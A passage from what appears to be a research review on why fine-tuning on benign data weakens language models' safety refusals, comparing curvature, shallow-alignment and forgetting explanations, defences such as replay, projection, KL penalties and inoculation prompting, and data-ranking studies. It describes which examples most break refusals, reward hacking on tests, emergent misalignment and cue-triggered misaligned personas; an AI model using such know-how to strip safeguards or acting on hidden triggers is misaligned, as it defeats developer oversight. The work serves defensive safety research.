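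The result is less informative than it sounds, because only a normalisation step and one matrix separate the final layer's state from the word scores. Replacing that state is nearly the same as replacing the answer's first word, so it would restore refusal wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

The patches in earlier layers were more useful, and their effect grew with depth. This suggests that late layers contribute to the change. But each patch altered the state at only one position, and later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's states for the rest of the prompt, so an early patch might fail even if the damage began early.

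### Full fine-tuning against LoRA

The training method made a large difference in the same study. The table shows results for the two original chat models after training on Alpaca. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1, attack success | Llama 3.1, MMLU | Qwen 2.5, attack success | Qwen 2.5, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
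| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Full with ASAM, 100 examples | 63.3% | 59.6% | 32.7% | 73.3% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| Full with ASAM, 5,000 examples | 68.5% | 35.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples made Llama's safety collapse and also lowered its MMLU score by almost 14 points. After 5,000 examples, its MMLU score was little better than guessing. The training settings were evidently harsh enough to damage the model in general. Qwen is better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile, because its attack success rate rose by 56 points while its MMLU score fell by less than five. LoRA on 5,000 examples similarly raised Llama's attack success rate much more than it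 lowered its MMLU score.

Guo and colleagues attribute the protection that LoRA and ASAM provide to reduced sharpness near the output. ASAM is the more direct test of this explanation because it is designed to find flat regions of the loss, and it gave Llama little protection. However, it looks for flat regions of the fine-tuning loss, and the loss on refusals may not be flat in the same places.

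As with the comparison of 138 models, this result calls for caution because the LoRA and full fine-tuning runs used different learning rates and batch sizes. *DataRx* (2026) compared learning rates directly and identifies them as an important influence on how far fine-tuning changes a model. In its tests, Mistral became substantially less safe even at a rate of 0.00002, which is lower than the 0.00005 Guo and colleagues used for full fine-tuning.

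A general loss of ability can also distort safety scores. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers. Some models learned to answer every prompt with a single letter or word, and an automated judge often labelled these meaningless replies unsafe. This error is less likely with Alpaca, which trains models to write full answers, but a model that has fallen to 28% on MMLU may well produce some nonsense. In the same study, two eight-billion-parameter models became less safe in the first one or two passes over the data but ended training about as safe as they had started.

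### Sharp or flat?

Springer and colleagues place alignment in directions of sharp curvature, while Guo and colleagues find that safety training makes the model much flatter. Distinguishing how concentrated the curvature is from how large it is resolves part of this apparent conflict, because an eigenvalue can be tiny and still account for most of a matrix's total.

The theory's predicted damage depends on the absolute curvature, so a hundredfold flattening would cut the early damage a hundredfold if everything else stayed the same. This is hard to reconcile with the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, which still complied with most harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

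One explanation is that curvature describes only small steps from the starting point. In the one-number model, curvature increases as the margin falls, so flatness at the start would delay the damage but not prevent it. Another explanation is that the fixed-target measurements mostly reflect each model's confidence.

### The first words of an answer

Fine-tuning could also damage refusal easily because safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared aligned models with their base versions and found that, on harmful answers, the two differed most over the first few tokens. The opening also largely determines what follows. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests,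 but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

Safety training changes little after the opening of a response, possibly because later refusal words produce small gradients. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that these words are easy to predict once a refusal has begun. If a base model gives the opening word a probability of 0.02, the gradient on that word's score is −0.98. For a later word with a probability of 0.95, it is −0.05. The paper's theorem assumes that late words become almost certain. In the two Llama models it measured, the average probability rose sharply after the opening but only to around 0.5, so the later gradients should be smaller but not zero.

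In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same decline in Llama 3.1 8B, where the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later on. They argue that early positions also receive more training because they influence every word that follows.

If refusal depends mainly on the opening words of a response, Fisher information should be concentrated, because many refusal examples adjust the same few word choices. Unrelated training could also easily weaken refusal. Each Alpaca example trains the model to begin with an answer, and that habit may carry over to harmful requests on unrelated subjects.

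In the 2024 study, Qi and colleagues tested how much a response's opening matters by fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the model's probabilities. The penalty was much stronger for the first five tokens than for the rest. After ordinary training on dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, it rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were barely worse (50.1 against 51.7). After training on database queries, the rate was 15.4% without the penalty and 3.2% with it. Gemma-1.1-7B lost little safety on either task even without the penalty, so the test provides less evidence about that model.

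Training can make safety less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the examples in preference training and measured how strongly three models suppressed unsafe words. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Qi and colleagues instead trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after an unsafe beginning. This model lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on benign data, but harmful data could still undo its refusals.

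## The view that safety is forgotten like any other skill

On the forgetting view, models stop refusing because of catastrophic forgetting, which can affect any skill that further training leaves out. Old and new tasks use the same weights, and the gradient of the new loss contains no information about the old task, so a training step changes whatever weights help with the new task, regardless of the effect on the old one. Freezing the weights would preserve every old skill but stop the network from learning anything new. Continual learning, the study of how to train on tasks in sequence, is largely a search for methods between unrestricted training and frozen weights.

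*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety training as the old task and a customer's data as the new one. If this is right, the loss of refusal needs no special explanation, because training on recipes interferes with refusal as it might with any other skill. This view doesn't require opposing gradients at the end of safety training. In the one-number model, even a behaviour with almost no opposition disappeared once its supporting examples were gone.

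Safety researchers and continual-learning researchers have developed much the same remedies. This is weak evidence that the loss of safety behaviour shares a mechanism with other forgetting, because any method that resists changes to refusals should help under all four views.

### Does safety fall further than other skills?

The main objection is that refusal seems more fragile than an ordinary skill. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, Qwen lost most of its refusals but little of its exam accuracy. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found a similar gap between refusals and newly learned skills. They used LoRA to train Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on Python code, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. The average attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Scores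 on the earlier tasks fell from their peak by an average of at most 2.3 points.

The comparison is rough, because attack success and summary-writing scores are measured in different units. A better reply is that forgetting depends on how much two tasks interfere. All three of these tasks reward the model for answering, and refusal is the only skill compared that requires not answering. But this reply brings the forgetting view close to the balance view, because it also explains the damage by the direction of the new gradients.

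The same models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests. Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 72.4% to 12.3% after fine-tuning. A general fall in the refusal margin would have this effect, because borderline requests have the smallest margins and would change first.

Training on code raised the attack success rate when it came first but lowered it in all four cases when it came last, in one of them from 72.9% to 57.9%. If refusals simply faded, each further task should have left the model less safe. After training on code, the rate was always between 58% and 67% for Mistral and between 20% and 30% for Llama, whatever had come before, so code seems to have moved each model towards a particular level of refusal instead of adding to the damage. Science questions had a less consistent effect on Llama, raising its rate to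 only 10.4% when they came first, while the average was 47.7% when they came last.

### Three ways to keep an old skill

Replay mixes stored examples of the old task into the new data. The total loss becomes

loss on new data + β × loss on stored examples

where β sets the weight of the stored examples. For safety, this puts back the missing refusals, so data withdrawal becomes a mixture shift. The one-number model suggests that a little replay should not achieve much, because if refusals make up 9% of the mixture, it ends up refusing 9% of the time. But that model cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If a small amount of replay works well in a real language model, the model must be separating the two, which leaves less conflict between refusals and ordinary answers.

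Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, needs no stored examples during fine-tuning. It adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to the old task:

loss on new data + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight and θᵢ* is its value after safety training. Fᵢ is the weight's own entry in the Fisher matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring tying each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for weights that matter more to refusals. Each spring exerts no force at first and pulls harder as the weight moves, until it balances the gradient of the new data. If that gradient is 0.1 and λ is 10, a weight with a Fisher value of 0.05 moves by 0.2, and one with a value of 0.5 moves by 0.02.

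This penalty treats each weight separately, so it misses how weights act together. In the earlier example with a refusal margin of 3u + 4v, one step of length 0.1 lowered the margin by 0.5, and another of the same length left it unchanged. With λ = 1, the penalty barely distinguishes them, at 0.0061 for the damaging step and 0.0052 for the harmless one. EWC also protects the most confident refusals least, because Fisher information shrinks as a model becomes more certain. If the one-number model trains only on compliance examples, keeping its refusal rate from falling to 50% requires a λ of at least 11 when it starts at 99%, but at least 543 when it starts at 99.99%.

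Gradient projection compares the step that would lower the loss on the new data with the step that would improve safety. If their inner product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

new step = task step − (task step · safety step ÷ ‖safety step‖²) × safety step

Suppose the task step is (2, −1) and the safety step is (0, 1). Their inner product is −1, so projection adds (0, 1) to the task step, which becomes (2, 0). Training continues in the first direction, which doesn't affect safety, and stops in the second. Projection adds just enough of the safety step each time to cancel the part of the task step that opposes it, whereas replay adds a fixed weight of safety data even when the task and safety steps don't conflict.

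### Results on benign and harmful data

Alssum and colleagues first gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sound harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on mathematics problems, film reviews or Python code. In a second version of each dataset, a tenth of the examples were harmful. Their projection method, A-GEM, recalculates the safety gradient from stored examples at every step. Their replay method, DER, penalises the squared difference between the model's token scores on stored examples and its scores on them before fine-tuning. The table shows attack success rates.

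| Method | Maths: benign / 10% harmful | Film reviews: benign / 10% harmful | Code: benign / 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 76.7% | 6.2% / 78.3% | 46.4% / 86.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% / not tested | 1.6% / not tested | 8.7% / not tested |
| Projection (A-GEM) | 0.9% / 16.6% | 1.6% / 15.0% | 0.4% / 6.8% |
| Replay (DER) | 0.5% / 2.3% | 0.7% / 5.9% | 0.5% / 1.7% |

The most informative result comes from fine-tuning on benign mathematics with A-GEM, a projection method that adds only enough of the safety gradient to cancel any opposition to it. Projection cut the attack success rate from 66.0% to 0.9%, and it would have had no effect if the mathematics gradients had never opposed the safety gradient. This is good evidence that gradients conflict during benign fine-tuning. It doesn't show that the same gradients were in balance beforehand, since the conflict may have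 appeared only after the model began to drift.

Projection did worse than replay when the data included harmful examples, probably because replay brings the model back after an error, while projection only cancels opposing gradients.

EWC failed to protect refusals during fine-tuning on mathematics. It did protect them during fine-tuning on code, but the model then solved only 8.5% of coding problems, compared with 20.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports a similarly weak result for Llama 3.1, where EWC lowered the attack success rate only from 44.2% to 40.2%. The weaknesses of a weight-by-weight penalty could explain these results, but neither study tested that explanation.

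### How much safety data does replay need?

Very few stored examples may be enough. When a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, DER held the attack success rate to 2.3% with 250 safety examples, 2.4% with 150 and 3.5% with 50. The customer's data had 5,000 examples, so 50 is only 1% of that number. In the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, by contrast, even 1,000 added refusals restored only part of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety. Alssum and colleagues had two advantages, since their stored examples came from the same collection as the original safety training and they matched the model's earlier scores instead of training on written refusals alone.

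Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated these two kinds of training signal. They mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task: 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. One version trained on the written answers, another matched the original model's token scores, and a third did both. The table gives averages over three task orders. XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound unsafe.

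| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: XSTest refusals | Llama: attack success | Llama: XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Written answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Matched scores | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Training on written answers made the models refuse far more than they originally had. On OR-Bench-hard, Mistral's refusals of harmless requests rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. The one-number model, in which s is the current probability of refusing and s₀ is the original one, suggests why. Training on a written refusal gives a gradient of s − 1, which keeps pushing s upwards. Matching the original probability gives a gradient of s − s₀, which is zero until the model changes. Matching therefore preserves the original behaviour, including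 its faults, and Mistral continued to comply with nearly half of the harmful requests.

The written answers also had a disproportionately large influence, because the researchers averaged the losses on task examples and replay examples separately within each batch. A single replayed example could therefore count as much as all the task examples in the same batch.

Score matching therefore tests more closely whether a developer can prevent forgetting without teaching a new policy, and it largely worked. The written refusals seem to have taught Llama something partly new. When the researchers removed the internal direction most associated with refusal, the score-matched model lost 71% of its refusals, but the model trained on written refusals lost only 6%.

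More harmless examples in the replay data reduced the over-refusal. In two task orders on Mistral, splitting the replay data evenly between harmful and harmless prompts lowered refusals on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 points and raised attack success by 1 to 6 points.

### SafeGrad and harmful data

Replay gets harder when a customer's data contain many harmful examples, because they push directly against the refusals. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines projection with a continuous pull towards the original model. At each step, it computes one gradient from the customer's data and another from a small safety set. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the customer's gradient. It then adds the safety gradient in full, so with equal weights the step (2, 0) from the earlier example becomes (2, 1).

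The safety gradient comes from a penalty on the KL divergence between the original model's token probabilities and the current model's, measured on harmful prompts.

Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with LoRA on a mixture of 1,000 film reviews and harmful answers, and used 100 safety examples. The table shows how the share of unsafe responses changed as the harmful share of the customer's data increased.

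| Method | 5% harmful | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1% | 16.7% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 37.5% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |

SafeGrad's average accuracy on the reviews was 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Projection may not account for all of the safety improvement. SafeGrad uses a batch of safety examples at every step and gives it the same weight as the customer's batch, whereas safety data makes up only 9% of the total in simple mixing. With 20% harmful data, the full method gave unsafe responses 4.4% of the time, compared with 11.7% for a version that trained on written refusals instead of using the KL penalty. A fair test of projection would keep the same safety batches and switch off only the projection.

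The researchers also measured the cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient, which was 0.02 for entirely benign data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. They conclude that benign data do not conflict with safety. This need not contradict the success of A-GEM on benign mathematics, because the researchers' standard task was film reviews, and benign reviews did little damage in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues. The average cosine can also be near zero even if the gradients conflict strongly at some steps.

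Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, found negative cosines in a large fraction of steps while training a Llama model on the same reviews, but their safety loss also required the model to refuse with its most safety-related neurons switched off, so the two sets of cosines are not directly comparable.

### Does projection protect more than the next step?

Projection uses the slope of the safety loss at the current weights, so it guarantees only that safety does not fall to first order. The loss may still curve upwards along a step that looks harmless. Suppose the safety loss is u²/2 − v. At u = v = 0, the safety step is again (0, 1), and projection again turns a task step of (2, −1) into (2, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, u rises to 0.2 and the safety loss rises by 0.02.

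A-GEM and SafeGrad, however, calculate a new projection at every step. In the same example, two steps at half the learning rate, with a fresh projection before each, raise the safety loss by only 0.0094. As the steps get smaller, the total error over the same stretch of training shrinks towards zero. Recalculating the projection also detects the curvature-driven drift that Springer and colleagues describe, once that drift has begun to affect the safety gradient.

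With a KL penalty, projection has no effect until the weights drift, because the fine-tuned and original models start out identical and the gradient of the penalty is zero. After the weights have moved by a small amount Δ, the gradient is about FΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix. It then points mainly along the directions to which the model's outputs are most sensitive, so SafeGrad uses curvature information even though it corrects only the slope.

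Some methods fix the protected directions in advance and don't recalculate them during fine-tuning. SafeLoRA, for example, projects an update onto directions calculated from the difference between the base and aligned weights. In experiments by Alssum and colleagues, attack success rates with SafeLoRA were 24.4% to 72.4% when a tenth of the data was harmful. Even a recalculated projection protects only the behaviour that the safety examples cover, so refusals on very different subjects may still weaken.

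### Why a KL penalty can do better than mixing

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to use a small set of good examples to keep a model aligned. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which causes emergent misalignment, meaning the model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Mixing in about 300 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour did not improve its answers to general questions. Giving those examples more weight did, but the model then learned less of the medical data. The two best trade-offs came from a KL penalty on the same examples and a form of preference training.

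A reader of the study found the gap puzzling, because a KL penalty should act much like a larger share of good examples if the good answers come from the original model. One difference is that each example carries more information with the penalty, which supplies the original model's probability for every token at each position, while a written answer supplies only the correct token. This matters most when examples are scarce. With ten safety examples, SafeGrad's rate of unsafe responses was 4.6% with the KL penalty and 31.5% with written refusals.

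*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports minimal benefit from a KL penalty over a sequence of tasks. In a second test by Azarbal and colleagues, a small model learned from mathematics examples to agree with users even when the users were wrong. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical ability and honest disagreement, though results varied widely over six random seeds.

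The researchers also built a toy version of the problem. They taught Gemma-2-2B to assign colours to points, using a rule that depended on an accompanying word. Then they changed the rule only for words for positive emotions, such as "happy". Accuracy on every other category fell to zero. They call this catastrophic forgetting, but zero accuracy suggests that the model was applying the new rule everywhere. If it had only lost the old rule, it would probably still have guessed some colours correctly.

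When the added examples contained one word from another category, the model mostly learned only that word. Adding five words from a single category also improved accuracy on categories absent from the added data. Accuracy was hardest to recover on words for negative emotions, which were the most similar to the retrained words. This suggests that replay in safety training has to cover requests similar to the new data, although a colour rule is very different from refusal.

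### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the prompts in the new data, without storing old examples or restricting the weights. A developer whose coding examples show cheating on tests would add an instruction to cheat, train on the same answers and leave the instruction out when using the model. Two teams introduced the method in October 2025.

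*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) explains that instructing the model to show the unwanted behaviour makes the training data less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. If a model would normally cheat with a probability of 0.01, an example of cheating has a gradient of size 0.99. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 0.8, the gradient shrinks to 0.2. The instruction can also account for the answer, so the model's usual character need not change. Unlike replay, which would add an opposing gradient, inoculation reduces the gradient from the cheating examples themselves.

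One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the inoculation prompt "You always speak in Spanish" was added during training, the model later answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the inoculation prompt, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the prompt was added to the Spanish half, the model learned to answer in French.

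The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on answers that exploit flaws in grading, and on unpopular tastes in art and music. In all three cases, a prompt describing the assistant as malicious and evil greatly reduced broad misalignment, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention flawed code did not protect the models trained on insecure code, so the prompt's meaning matters.

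A two-stage experiment supports their explanation. The researchers first taught a Qwen model that a persona named Bob speaks Spanish and one named Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak it. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the learning of capitals.

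Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on code that cheats on tests, misleading cues in restaurant reviews, excessive agreement with users and toxic replies. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings without substantially weakening the wanted skill. Prompts that brought out more of the behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations of 0.57 for cheating in Mixtral, 0.57 for agreement, 0.69 for toxicity and 0.90 for misleading cues.

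Some of the results do not fit the simple explanation. None of the four prompts made a Qwen base model cheat before fine-tuning, yet fine-tuning with two of them increased the number of correct solutions it wrote, even though every training example was a cheat. Small changes of wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced excessive agreement, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. In two settings, preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakened with longer training.

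A model's existing safety training can also make misalignment harder to bring out with a prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to bring out emergent misalignment often failed in the original model, perhaps because it refused to comply. Asking it to play a villainous adviser worked better.

Inoculation has a more basic limit in benign fine-tuning, because a developer has to know the unwanted behaviour and describe it, and Alpaca contains no obvious bad behaviour. The method is better suited to data with a known flaw.

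### Behaviour that returns with a cue

A model can pass ordinary safety tests after inoculation and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its answers to such questions. With an inoculation prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character during training, seven of ten runs produced models that made the claim in at most 1% of answers. But when the researchers brought back that prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the persona at a substantial rate.

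Mixing in good data had a similar weakness. GPT-4o models trained on a mix of helpful, harmless conversations and up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the questions came with a template that resembled the coding data, the model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The good examples had taught the model to behave well in some contexts without removing the harmful behaviour from others.

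Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production reinforcement learning, where a model probably learns from its own answers. To approximate this, they trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written itself under an inoculation prompt. Harmless variants of the prompt caused no misalignment after this training, but the exact prompt still produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

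## Do conflicting examples cause the damage?

If the balance view is right, a customer's fine-tuned model should still refuse if the customer leaves out the benign examples that push against refusals. If the curvature view is right, leaving them out should help less. Several teams have ranked benign examples by how much damage each was expected to cause, then compared the results of training on different parts of the ranking.

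### Some benign examples do much more harm

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, ranked examples from Alpaca and Dolly by the direction of their gradients. An example ranked high if its gradient resembled those of harmful answers more than those of refusals. Fine-tuning on a hundred random Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 13.0%. The hundred highest-ranked examples raised it to 66.5%, and the hundred lowest-ranked to 3.8%. The Alpaca results are close to what the balance view predicts. The Dolly results fit less well, because the lowest-ranked examples raised the rate more (to 17.5%) than random ones did (to 8.2%).

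However, examples chosen without using gradient direction can do about as much damage. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked examples only by the lengths of their gradients and answers. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 3.47 after training on their top hundred Alpaca examples and 1.13 after training on random ones. In the same test, it scored 3.52 after training on examples chosen by He and colleagues' ranking. A gradient can be long for many reasons unrelated to refusal.

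How similar the examples are to each other also matters. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) grouped benign examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were. A hundred examples from one group in Alpaca produced a harmfulness rate of 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data. In Dolly the rates were 68.7% and 52.3%.

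Hsiung and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting to a narrow kind of data. A related explanation is that similar examples could move the weights much further per step, even without opposing refusals, because their gradients cancel less when averaged than perpendicular gradients do. The comparison is confounded, however, because the Alpaca group consisted of requests for lists, which were also common among the examples that He and colleagues ranked highest.

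The same team also trained their own aligned versions of Llama-2 on safety examples that either resembled the later fine-tuning data or did not. The resemblance raised attack success after fine-tuning by up to 10.33%. Overlap between the two datasets would explain this, but so might a lack of variety, since safety examples chosen to resemble one task are probably less varied.

### Leaving out the largest gradients

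The best-known filtering result comes from *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, published in April 2026. Bach and colleagues used LoRA to train three aligned models on Dolly, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, one after another. From each batch, they dropped examples with unusually high or low loss, then kept the 20% of the batch whose gradients were closest to the median in length. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over the four stages and three seeds.

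| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Fifth with mid-length gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Training on less data already does less damage, so the random fifth is the fairer comparison. Filtering still cut the rate by between two fifths and two thirds relative to that baseline. The filtered models did about as well on the tasks as those trained on everything, so they did not stay safe simply by learning less. Filtering also helped in two other task orders, where Llama's rate was 1.0% and 0.8%, against 7.8% and 15.5% with random selection.

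Filtering did not prevent all of the damage. In a separate test on the same harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5 and Llama models had rates of 2.1% and 3.2%.

The filter also may not have removed conflict, because it selects examples by the length of their gradients, not the direction. In a sample of Dolly, the examples with the longest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group. Such short answers concentrate training on the opening words, where safety training also has most of its effect. Guan and colleagues found that very short answers weaken refusals and gave the same explanation. The harm could therefore come from these examples' effect on the opening words rather than from conflict.

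Bach and colleagues argue that particular examples cause the damage, because capping the length of the gradient helped much less than filtering. On Qwen2.5, the best cap lowered attack success only to 31.2%. But this kind of cap shortens the combined gradient of a whole batch, and the longest individual gradients still dominate its direction. The result is good evidence that the choice of examples matters, but the long gradients may not have opposed refusal.

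In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ranked examples by how far they shift a model's internal activity towards complying, and found that training on the low-ranked ones preserved safety. The examples they found damaging were often open-ended questions with longer answers, almost the opposite of the short-answer tasks that Bach and colleagues removed, so benign data may weaken refusals in more than one way.

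The largest removal test did select examples by gradient direction. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public training set for chat models, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. They dropped the top-scoring fifth, trained three small models on the rest, and attacked each model with strings of text optimised to make it comply. Attack success fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. When a language model chose which fifth to drop by reading the examples, the rates were 47.3%, 39% and 46%, so the gradients contained information that the language model did not find in the text.

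Still, about four fifths of the attacks that had worked before still succeeded. If a small set of conflicting examples had caused most of the weakness, removing those examples should have stopped more attacks. However, the scores were rough because they came from the last four blocks of a model with 0.6 billion weights. An optimised attack is also a harder test than a plain harmful request.

### Training on the least conflicting examples

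Guo and colleagues also trained only on the hundred least conflicting examples in Alpaca, picked by two methods. They used full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the two versions with extra safety training. The table compares the resulting attack success rates with those after training on a hundred random examples.

| Model before fine-tuning | Random | Least conflicting, first ranking | Least conflicting, second ranking |
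|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is, but that damage can occur without it. Under the first ranking, avoiding conflict prevented between a seventh and a third of the rise in attack success. Under the second, the model with the most safety training did worse after fine-tuning on the low-conflict set than on random data, although the seven-point gap is based on two seeds and could be chance.

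The conclusion depends on whether the rankings measured conflict, and there is reason to doubt that either did. The second ranking uses Guan and colleagues' method, which is based on gradient length and answer length. Its lowest-ranked examples have small gradients, short answers or both, but those gradients may point in any direction.

The first ranking uses direction but compares each example only with harmful answers. He et al. tried a ranking of this kind on Llama-2, and the Alpaca examples least similar to the harmful ones did slightly more damage than the most similar (53.1% against 46.6%). They got the right order only when they also subtracted each example's similarity to refusals.

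Suppose, for example, that a weight change has two parts, one for style and one for compliance. Training on a harmful answer produces the change (3, 1), and training on a refusal in similar prose produces (3, −1). A benign example that produces (−1, 1) pushes towards compliance, but its inner product with the harmful answer is −2, so it looks safe. Another that produces (2, −1) pushes towards refusal, but its inner product with the harmful answer is 5, so it looks harmful. Subtracting each example's inner product with the refusal cancels the shared style and gives 2 and −2, so the example that pushes towards compliance now scores higher.

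A ranking also shows only how examples compare with each other, so the hundred least conflicting examples in Alpaca may still conflict with refusals.

The choice of model matters too. He and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes as Guo and colleagues, yet a hundred random Alpaca examples took Llama-2 only to 13.0%. The two studies used different harmful requests and judges, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points. Ordinary drift did little harm in Llama-2, so the outcome depended largely on which examples were chosen. Llama-3.1 was trained harshly enough to lower its score on a general exam by 14 points, and under those conditions almost any hundred examples would be enough to cause the damage.

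### Better rankings under milder training

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports a gentler test on the same Llama-3.1 model. The researchers split 5,000 benign examples into fifths by estimated risk and used LoRA to train a separate model on each fifth. Their own ranking compares the direction of each example's weight change with the directions from the original model to a safer version and to an unsafe one. The table shows attack success after training on the highest-risk and lowest-risk fifths.

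| Ranking | Dolly: highest / lowest | Alpaca: highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient compared with harmful and safe answers (He and colleagues) | 56.6% / 16.9% | 33.1% / 26.7% |
| Gradient length and answer length (Guan and colleagues) | 22.9% / 27.6% | 77.3% / 38.9% |
| Direction towards an unsafe or a safer model | 79.8% / 4.7% | 65.8% / 0.4% |

The older rankings, including the one that Guo and colleagues borrowed from Guan and colleagues, were poor at finding harmless data. With the newer ranking, a thousand low-risk examples did little damage. This suggests that the "low-conflict" sets in the harsher test contained more conflict than their name implies.

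The researchers computed the newer ranking's scores at partly fine-tuned versions of the model, and sometimes switched to another version when their first choice did not predict the damage consistently. For Llama on Alpaca they used their fourth choice, so the 0.4% figure is partly a product of that search. The Dolly result came from their first choice.

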